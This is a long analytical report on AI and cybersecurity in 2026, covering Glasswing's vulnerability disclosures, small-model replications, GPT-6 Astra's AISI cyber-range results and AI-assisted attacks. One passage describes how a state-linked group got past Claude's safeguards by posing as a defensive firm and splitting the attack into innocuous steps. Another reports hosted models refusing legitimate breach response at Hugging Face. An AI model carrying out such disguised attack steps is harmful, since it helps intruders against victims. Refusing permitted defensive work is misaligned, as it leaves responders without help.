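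On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

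This is a serious concession from a company with valuable secrets, and it partly keeps the 2023 promise of outside evaluation. But earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and those with less access than METR may need its approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If Apollo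 hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Transluce, one of the four groups, described its task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups and OpenAI's decision to admit them without being forced to, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in late September,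 and did not mention Altman's stronger commitment.

Evaluators can check what a company does, but they don't slow it down. Slowing companies down depends on Amodei's second and third steps, to which politicians have been less receptive than his rivals. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello, and three months later he was asking those institutions for permission to coordinate.

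## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public and given to defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. In testing, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

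Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the programme, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security.

Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to exploit software flaws it had found. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but could hardly ever turn one into a working exploit by itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Engineers at Anthropic with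 no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called this ability a primary reason for the limited rollout.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning; Anthropic had not trained it to hack. Mythos Preview is therefore an imperfect example of a company building a dangerous capability to defend against it. Anthropic built a better general model, discovered what it could do and then looked for a safe way to use it. The argument from defence explains why Anthropic shared the model as it did much better than it explains why Anthropic trained it.

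Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compared the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. In the short term, though, attackers could gain the advantage if developers released such models carelessly. Garfinkel and Dafoe described the same pattern, in which attackers benefit first and defenders later, and Glasswing was an attempt to get defenders through the dangerous period early. The developer Simon Willison agreed in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that some restriction was needed.

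### Found, confirmed, reported and repaired

People quote very different numbers for what Glasswing has achieved, partly because they count different things. A candidate is anything a model flags as a possible flaw. Reviewers confirm some candidates, someone reports the confirmed flaws to the software's maintainers, and the maintainers may write a patch.

In its first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most were in the partners' own products, and outsiders can't check the count because the partners have not published a list. Cloudflare said it found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla said it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

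The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes totals on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November, and keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's first totals to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* (2026) listed the number of flaws that outside firms had reviewed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has checked the ledger against the dashboard, first in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and then in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

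| Date (2026) | Candidates | Confirmed, of those reviewed | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger, as VulnCheck counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,726 of 1,900 | 1,596 | 97 | — |
| 8 September | 26,153 | — | — | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 of 6,376 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The figures cover flaws of every severity. They also include flaws found by other Claude models, so they do not measure what Mythos Preview alone contributed.

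By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them by November, up from 6% in May. That is still low after seven months, but it is a fairer measure than VulnCheck's, which divided 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates. VulnCheck called the result "a staggering failure", but maintainers had not yet been told about most of those candidates, so they could not have fixed them.

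Anthropic's two records also differ. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. Some of the difference may arise because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after a waiting period. Garrity separately traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger probably undercounts. The dashboard's higher total is harder for outsiders to verify.

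In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized this kind of secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly answers this objection because each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. The code does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company hasn't changed its claim since recording it. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw was serious, or even real.

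The evidence on that point is weaker when the reviewers are less closely tied to Anthropic. In April, its contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. In September, Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that severely. The samples differ, but the maintainers' figure deserves the most weight because they know their software best and have no stake in Glasswing's reputation.

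In November, 94% of reviewed findings counted as "true positives", but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the term includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer won't fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much less favourable experience. He received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck found that, of 34 published reports, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Curl is unusually well examined, so a larger share of the reports on other projects may be valid.

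VulnCheck also noted that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, and took this to mean that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the programme's purpose.

### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

A model can examine a thousand projects at once, but people have to do several things with each flaw it reports. Somebody reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainer has to understand the report and design a patch that breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the patch. Anthropic's figure for patches doesn't cover installation, a step many of WannaCry's victims had not taken.

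Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and other people's AI tools were already flooding them with poor bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that Anthropic tries to agree with each project on a pace it can sustain before sending a large batch of reports.

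Going by the dashboard, maintainers patched 532 reported flaws between 22 May and 2 November, a little over three a day. At that rate, the 4,458 reports still open in November would take nearly four years to clear. The actual time is probably shorter, because some reports will prove mistaken or trivial and Anthropic thinks it misses some patches. But the models will also find more flaws in the meantime.

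Repairs went much faster when the code's owners made them. In May, Anthropic said that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. By November, Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Both numbers are Anthropic's own, and an "issue" may be very minor. Even so, a weaker public model used by people with authority to change the code seems to have led to more repairs than all of Anthropic's open-source reports did in seven months. If repair is the bottleneck, money for maintainers may do more good than a stronger model.

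Anthropic responded to the backlog by moving some of the checking to the maintainers. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which lets a project request a scan and sort through the results itself, and said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The dashboard listed 3,225 such reports in November, after Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings. Shifting the checking gets warnings out sooner, but it leaves the most tedious part of the job to people already short of time, as Stenberg's 19 false alarms show.

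A long queue of unreported flaws is also dangerous. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out through that review process. Some of the remainder are duplicates or flaws that no maintainer would fix, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report. A thief would find those bugs as useful as the flaw behind EternalBlue, which the NSA kept secret because it wanted to use it. Other people can also find the same flaws in the meantime. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

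Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that its own models found twice, so VulnCheck seems to have misread the roughly 1,650 duplicates as further evidence of such rediscovery.

Software companies usually wait 90 days after a flaw is privately reported before it is published, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic plans to cut the period to 30 days for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. A shorter wait gives attackers less time to find the flaw independently, but it also gives overstretched maintainers less time to fix it. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview can build exploits for flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched, so attackers with such a model could use even a published patch to develop an exploit.

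### Small models and the same flaws

If cheaper models could have found the same flaws, defenders did not need Mythos Preview. AISLE, a small company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, tested this within days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving small models, most of them open-weight, the code around flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was harder. One small model reconstructed the whole problem and proposed roughly the right fix, but most of the others missed important parts, and one that had done well on FreeBSD classified the code as sound.

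Fort had already picked out the faulty function for the models and explained where its input came from. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that telling a model where to look, and roughly what to look for, removes the hard part of the task.

A reader on X then exposed a more basic weakness by giving one of the small models the *repaired* FreeBSD code. The model still reported a flaw. Fort ran the same check on six models, three times each, and published the results. Every model found the real flaw every time, but they raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model was right throughout.

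False alarms matter far more in a whole program than in one chosen passage. Suppose a program has 10,000 passages, of which ten contain a flaw, and a model catches all ten but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will produce 1,009 warnings, about 99% of them false. Someone who tested the model on only the ten flawed passages would think it was perfect. Finding flaws in a real program therefore requires a way to discard false warnings. Anthropic had Mythos Preview run the software to test suspected flaws, then had a fresh copy of the model check whether each report was real and interesting.

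Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, dealt with much of this objection. It described a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, without choosing where to look, and then has the model check its own findings over several rounds. With these checks, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty file and raised a false alarm in one of 18 on the repaired file.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan used one of OpenAI's smallest models and turned up hundreds of possible flaws. His team examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and reported several that looked real, including one that had been in the code for about 26 years. FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time he wrote. Running the models for all these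 experiments cost less than $100. Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 searching OpenBSD, but that is a different system and the search yielded dozens of findings, so the costs are not directly comparable.

This is good evidence that defenders could have started without Mythos Preview. FreeBSD also credited AISLE and Anthropic with three security advisories each in the same release cycle. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the same cybersecurity bugs Anthropic showcased* described a second replication, in which Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both already on sale.

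But AISLE has a commercial interest in arguing that the surrounding system matters more than the model, because it sells such systems. Fort also knew about the first FreeBSD flaw before he designed the scanner. He acknowledged that the scanner looks mainly for one family of errors in how programs use memory, and that it would probably miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found.

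The small models fell furthest behind at writing exploits. They reasoned well about whether the FreeBSD flaw was dangerous, but none thought of the method Mythos Preview had used to get around the main obstacle to exploiting it, and Fort did not let them try to build a working attack. He argued that defenders seldom need a complete exploit, since most of their work is finding, checking and patching flaws. If he is right, the ability that made Mythos Preview too dangerous to release is the one defenders need least. But as with EternalBlue, a working exploit shows how serious a flaw is, and that proof may be quite useful to maintainers who have to sort through false reports.

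Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's ability to carry out attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that it improved on earlier models, significantly so in simulated attacks that take many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* noted that the model still could not reliably attack well-defended networks. Mythos Preview may thus have been a large advance for attackers and a smaller one for people looking for bugs.

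### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic never claimed the lead would last. The News' *Project Glasswing explained* quoted Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, as saying the world should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months".

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of its cyber ranges. It did not quite match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said in May was the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges from start to finish. But OpenAI must have been training its model before it heard about Mythos Preview, which is strong evidence that the capability was coming whatever Anthropic did.

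Meserole argued that nobody should have been surprised. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a test of software engineering would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, only a little above the forecast. But the trend he traced is in coding and finding flaws. It is weaker evidence about writing exploits, where Anthropic's results jumped from two to 181 between consecutive models.

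A rival's success does not by itself end the defenders' head start. OpenAI gave such abilities to vetted defenders through its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, so attackers might still have had nothing as good for some months. The head start depends more on when a comparable model becomes available without safeguards, and an open-weight release would make one available to everyone at once. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, which would make them about as capable as the best models of the previous winter, before Mythos Preview. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

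That is very little time for repairs, since the usual waiting period of 90 days, plus 45 for users to install the patch, takes four and a half months. By early November, when even the longer of these estimates had passed, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The partners had probably done better with their own products, and they had started several weeks before the announcement. But the head start was almost certainly too short for software maintained by volunteers.

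Some attackers were already using AI models weaker than Mythos Preview. In May, Google's Threat Intelligence Group confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find a zero-day and build an exploit that worked in the wild, according to an article in The Next Web about Chinese attempts to copy American models. The flaw let the attacker get past two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. So defenders had a head start on the most advanced exploits, but not on AI-assisted hacking in general.

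Anthropic widened access as the gap closed. In May it hoped to release models of this class to the public once it had much stronger safeguards. On 6 October, six months after the first announcement, it set up three tiers of access that let vetted security professionals use its strongest models with fewer blocks. The models on offer included a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, so the original was no longer the best model available to defenders.

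### How the capability reached other people

Withholding Mythos Preview left Anthropic's earlier products on the market. In November 2025 the company had reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used one of them, the coding tool Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. Its members told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and split the attack into steps that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, although it also produced passwords that did not work.

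The campaign used a model from a company founded to be careful, and a false story about defence was enough to get past the model's safeguards. This counts seriously against Anthropic's claim to protect others. But Anthropic caught the group because the attack ran on Anthropic's own service, where the company could see what was happening and close the accounts. Nobody would have been watching in that way if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

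Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack. Criminals with little skill were also using AI to make money, for instance by building and selling ransomware.

A rival with access to a model can keep some of its ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. The Next Web reported that Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. Moonshot's questions focused on coding, computer vision and the reasoning an agent needs.

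The number of exchanges does not measure how much ability the three companies gained, and Anthropic, which competes with them, has an interest in making the amount sound large. None of the reported exchanges was specifically about hacking. But if skill at exploits comes from general coding skill, as Carlini and colleagues found with Mythos Preview, a developer that copies a model's coding ability may also copy some of its hacking ability. If that developer then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can use the model without safeguards.

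Restricting Mythos Preview did help against distillation, because a company can't distil a model it can't query, and 24,000 fake accounts are no use when Anthropic chooses which organisations get access. Each organisation that joins weakens this protection a little, because its staff and contractors could misuse the model or lose their login details. The Next Web described an expansion to about 150 organisations, including Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic can't avoid this risk altogether, because a defensive programme has to grow to be useful, and fifty large partners maintain only part of the world's software.

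Anthropic may also have deliberately given the capability to an attacker, the NSA. The Next Web, citing TechTimes, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt Mythos for its operations. Unnamed sources said the NSA could use it against networks in countries including China and Iran. The report is second-hand and describes possible uses rather than known attacks. It is at least plausible, because Anthropic had said in April that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials.

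If the news is true, the NSA is again both a defender and an attacker, as it was with EternalBlue. The flaws most useful to it for attacks would be those nobody has reported, while Glasswing exists to report them. A Chinese or Iranian official reading the same news would also find it hard to see the programme as purely defensive, which is how Jervis's security dilemma begins.

### When the government took the model offline

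In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department had Mythos taken offline over export controls, the rules on which technologies may leave the country. Mythos later returned with new guardrails. CyberScoop's *A builder’s view of the AI arms race* places the launch, suspension and return within a "wild six weeks". The page introduces an interview with David Slater of Armadin, which builds security products on frontier models and so depends on access to them.

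One possibility raised in the interview is that such controls do little to weaken adversaries, who can turn to open-weight models. According to the interview, Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 seemed to be closing the gap while the American ones were offline. They were catching up in intelligence, in how long they could work on a task, and in "willingness", Slater's word for readiness to help with an attack. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, and it is more alarming than the AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months.

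Even a short suspension uses up part of the defenders' short head start. It also hurts the wrong people, since only the organisations that obeyed the rules lose access. Export controls can still make sense if they keep a model from foreign attackers, or from developers who would distil it. But here defenders were using the same model, and many of them were abroad or had staff abroad.

Fort, by contrast, argued in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the defensive capability people were afraid of losing had never been "locked inside Mythos in the first place". That claim benefits his own product, but his experiments give it some support, at least for finding flaws. A security team that can switch between several models is less exposed to a government order than one that relies entirely on the strongest model.

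Slater was also concerned about the hundreds of thousands of organisations that never had access. A small group of well-funded defenders can't protect them all directly. The group can fix software that these organisations use, but the fixes only help those that install the updates.

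## GPT-6 Astra and whether defenders need an equally strong model

Organisations that never had access to Claude Mythos Preview are at a serious disadvantage only if defending a network takes a model as strong as the attacker's. Much of the best evidence on this concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on a simulated company network that it had designed to resist attack, and both reached their target in every run they completed. Yet the British government then advised companies mostly on patches, passwords and backups.

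### Two simulated networks

AISI's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, poorly defended company network with a deliberate weakness. Taking over the network requires 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

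AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* listed protections including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software. Nobody planted a way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* noted that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

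The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their task was to gain control of the network's research section, and AISI didn't tell them how.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model that succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed twelve times out of twelve in about one of every 15 sets of twelve runs, so that result doesn't show that the model never fails. But the gap between the Astra models and Sol is too wide to be explained by luck.

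### What the test left out

Several conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automated security software but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

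The most important caveat is that AISI misconfigured a router, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise". The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network than of whether they could have broken in. Real intruders often get that far. Microsoft's incident responders found that 23% of the intrusions they investigated in the year to June 2026 began with phishing, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the router doesn't explain the difference between the models.

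Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet connection and no human partner, and the network had none of the old machines and forgotten accounts that build up in a real company. AISI regards its results as a minimum, because better tools or a bigger budget might improve them.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. But he said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

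### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI had reached a similar judgement before AISI published anything. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, which no earlier model had received.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's tests, experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working exploits.

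Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found a sharp improvement over Sol and a real risk to real-world systems, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That last finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's definition. The most likely explanation is that "hardened" has no fixed meaning. The term can describe a browser or an unmonitored network like Zero Energy, but neither is the same as a bank with a good security team on duty. AISI said its own results supported the Critical rating.

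OpenAI decided to release Astra with stronger safeguards and to restrict access to its advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get access first, followed by other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reported that, in a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. About one attempt in 12 therefore got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has other layers of protection.

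The same safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes slow or block legitimate security work, and expected this to happen more at launch than it ultimately intended. SANS reported that after the attack on Hugging Face that July, Hugging Face's responders used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the hosted models had refused the work. In an emergency, a defender may get more help from a weaker model that does the work than from a stronger one that refuses, while attackers who run an open-weight model don't have to make that choice.

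### How one generation can change the result

Zero Energy is good evidence that defenders should keep pace with new models. A company that had tested a similar network with Sol, OpenAI's July model, would have found no way through and might have concluded that the network was safe. The human experts who reviewed the design hadn't found a complete route either. Only newer models, including Astra, which arrived in September, exposed the problem.

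Irregular's results suggest how such a small gap in time can matter so much. The two models were close on short, separate tasks, with Sol succeeding in 94% of the network attack tasks and Astra in all of them. The difference was larger on longer scenarios, where a model has to get many things right in a row.

A modest improvement in skill can make an unreliable attacker dangerous. In a hypothetical attack with 32 steps, all of which must succeed, an attacker with a 94% chance of success at each step completes the attack about 14% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 99%, the attacker completes it about 72% of the time.

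Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If ordinary precautions bring the attacker's chance of success at each step back down from 99% to 94%, the overall chance falls from 72% to 14%, without the defender needing any model. Real attacks are more complicated, because a model can retry a failed step or look for a way around it, though a retry also gives a security team another chance to notice.

The NCSC's advice follows this logic. Haigh told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, repair serious flaws within hours, watch continuously for intruders, protect administrators' accounts, and rehearse their response to a break-in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. The advice doesn't prove that conventional security is enough, though. Zero Energy followed many of these practices and was still compromised,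 and the NCSC has to give advice that companies can act on whether or not OpenAI will sell them its best model.

Defence involves at least five tasks: finding flaws, fixing them, limiting access, detecting intruders and recovering afterwards. Some of these tasks need a strong model much more than others.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AISLE's experiments with small models suggested that a good process can find many software flaws without the strongest model. A British government trial led to a similar conclusion. In the trial, described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine public bodies spent a month using frontier models to search published government code. They reported 407 weaknesses, some already known, for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per weakness. They fixed all the critical ones. The Centre concluded that the model "matters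 less than how it's used", and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well.

But a model near the frontier is still a strong model, and the trial was not a controlled comparison. Scanning code is also easier than what Zero Energy required. There, the model had to combine what it learned on different machines to find a route through a whole network, which Astra could do but Sol could not. Finding such routes is the part of defence most likely to need a model as strong as the attacker's.

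Fixing flaws depends much less on the model. Once a company installs a sound patch, no attacker can use the flaw, however capable. The difficulty is installing the patch in time. Microsoft put the median time between the discovery of a flaw in the wild and a working attack at well under 24 hours, and it expects known but unrepaired flaws to pile up for years. Sophos (2026) reported that in June the American cybersecurity agency CISA cut the deadline for government bodies to repair the highest-risk flaws to three days. If Microsoft's figure is right, even three days is too long.

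Microsoft sent Linux's maintainers 59 bug reports produced with its own AI scanner, and 38 fixes have gone into the software. That is a much higher rate than the 12% for Glasswing's open-source reports. One likely reason is that maintainers can handle 59 reports from a single company more easily than thousands.

### Limiting access, and how Storm-0940 got in

In the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI was restricting Astra, attackers used a free AI tool called ARTEX in an attack through the software company ConnectWise. On 21 October Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation (Singh, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, 2026). ARTEX uses AI agents to carry out a security test from start to finish, and Microsoft described it as able to "use any AI model" (The Vanguard USA, *Microsoft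 ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, 2026).

The campaign's agents made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, all of which failed. Automatic lockouts accounted for almost 98% of that activity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. These lockouts, which block an account after a few wrong guesses, work against strong models as well as weak ones.

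The group had more success with stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's own apps, which customers had already allowed into their cloud systems. The attackers tried to get into more than 2,250 organisations this way, and the security firm Huntress saw successful sign-ins at more than 300. Microsoft said most of the attempts failed, and that a successful sign-in doesn't prove anyone took data.

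Valid credentials also work for anyone who holds them, so a stronger model on the customers' side would not by itself have kept the attackers out. Customers could have given the apps fewer permissions, and somebody could have cancelled the credentials sooner. The AI mattered because of its speed. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, so a company that reviews its alerts each morning would have responded far too late.

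Attackers use AI for more than doing simple things quickly. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* described a case from Palo Alto Networks in which someone used a frontier model to breach a company's network in under 10 hours. Palo Alto Networks estimated that several people would have needed about two weeks. It sells protection against such attacks, but its account fits what AISI found.

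### Catching an intruder

Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, which may be the biggest difference between it and a well-run company. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would have given a security team more than five hours to notice the attack. Irregular found that Astra scored 52% at avoiding detection, barely above Sol's 51%, although it had improved at nearly everything else. Haigh thought attacks like these would be detectable, but added that detection only helps if defenders react in time.

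Many models also had trouble with the later stages of an attack. Ensign InfoSecurity, a security company in Singapore, tested ten frontier models and published the results in August. All ten got into the test system, a step Ensign considered trivial, but at least half struggled to consistently steal login details and move between systems. Astra was released after Ensign's results were published, and Zero Energy suggests that the newest models have fewer of these problems.

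One cheap way to catch an intruder is to plant decoys, such as a file of fake passwords that no employee has any reason to open. Anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. Three researchers at Horizon3, which sells automated security testing, tested whether decoys work on AI, and the company summarised their study in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). They showed 21 models 174 examples of what an attacker might see while exploring a network, and asked which items to attack. The models chose decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study. When a model had flagged a suspected trap, it still chose the trap in 73% of cases.

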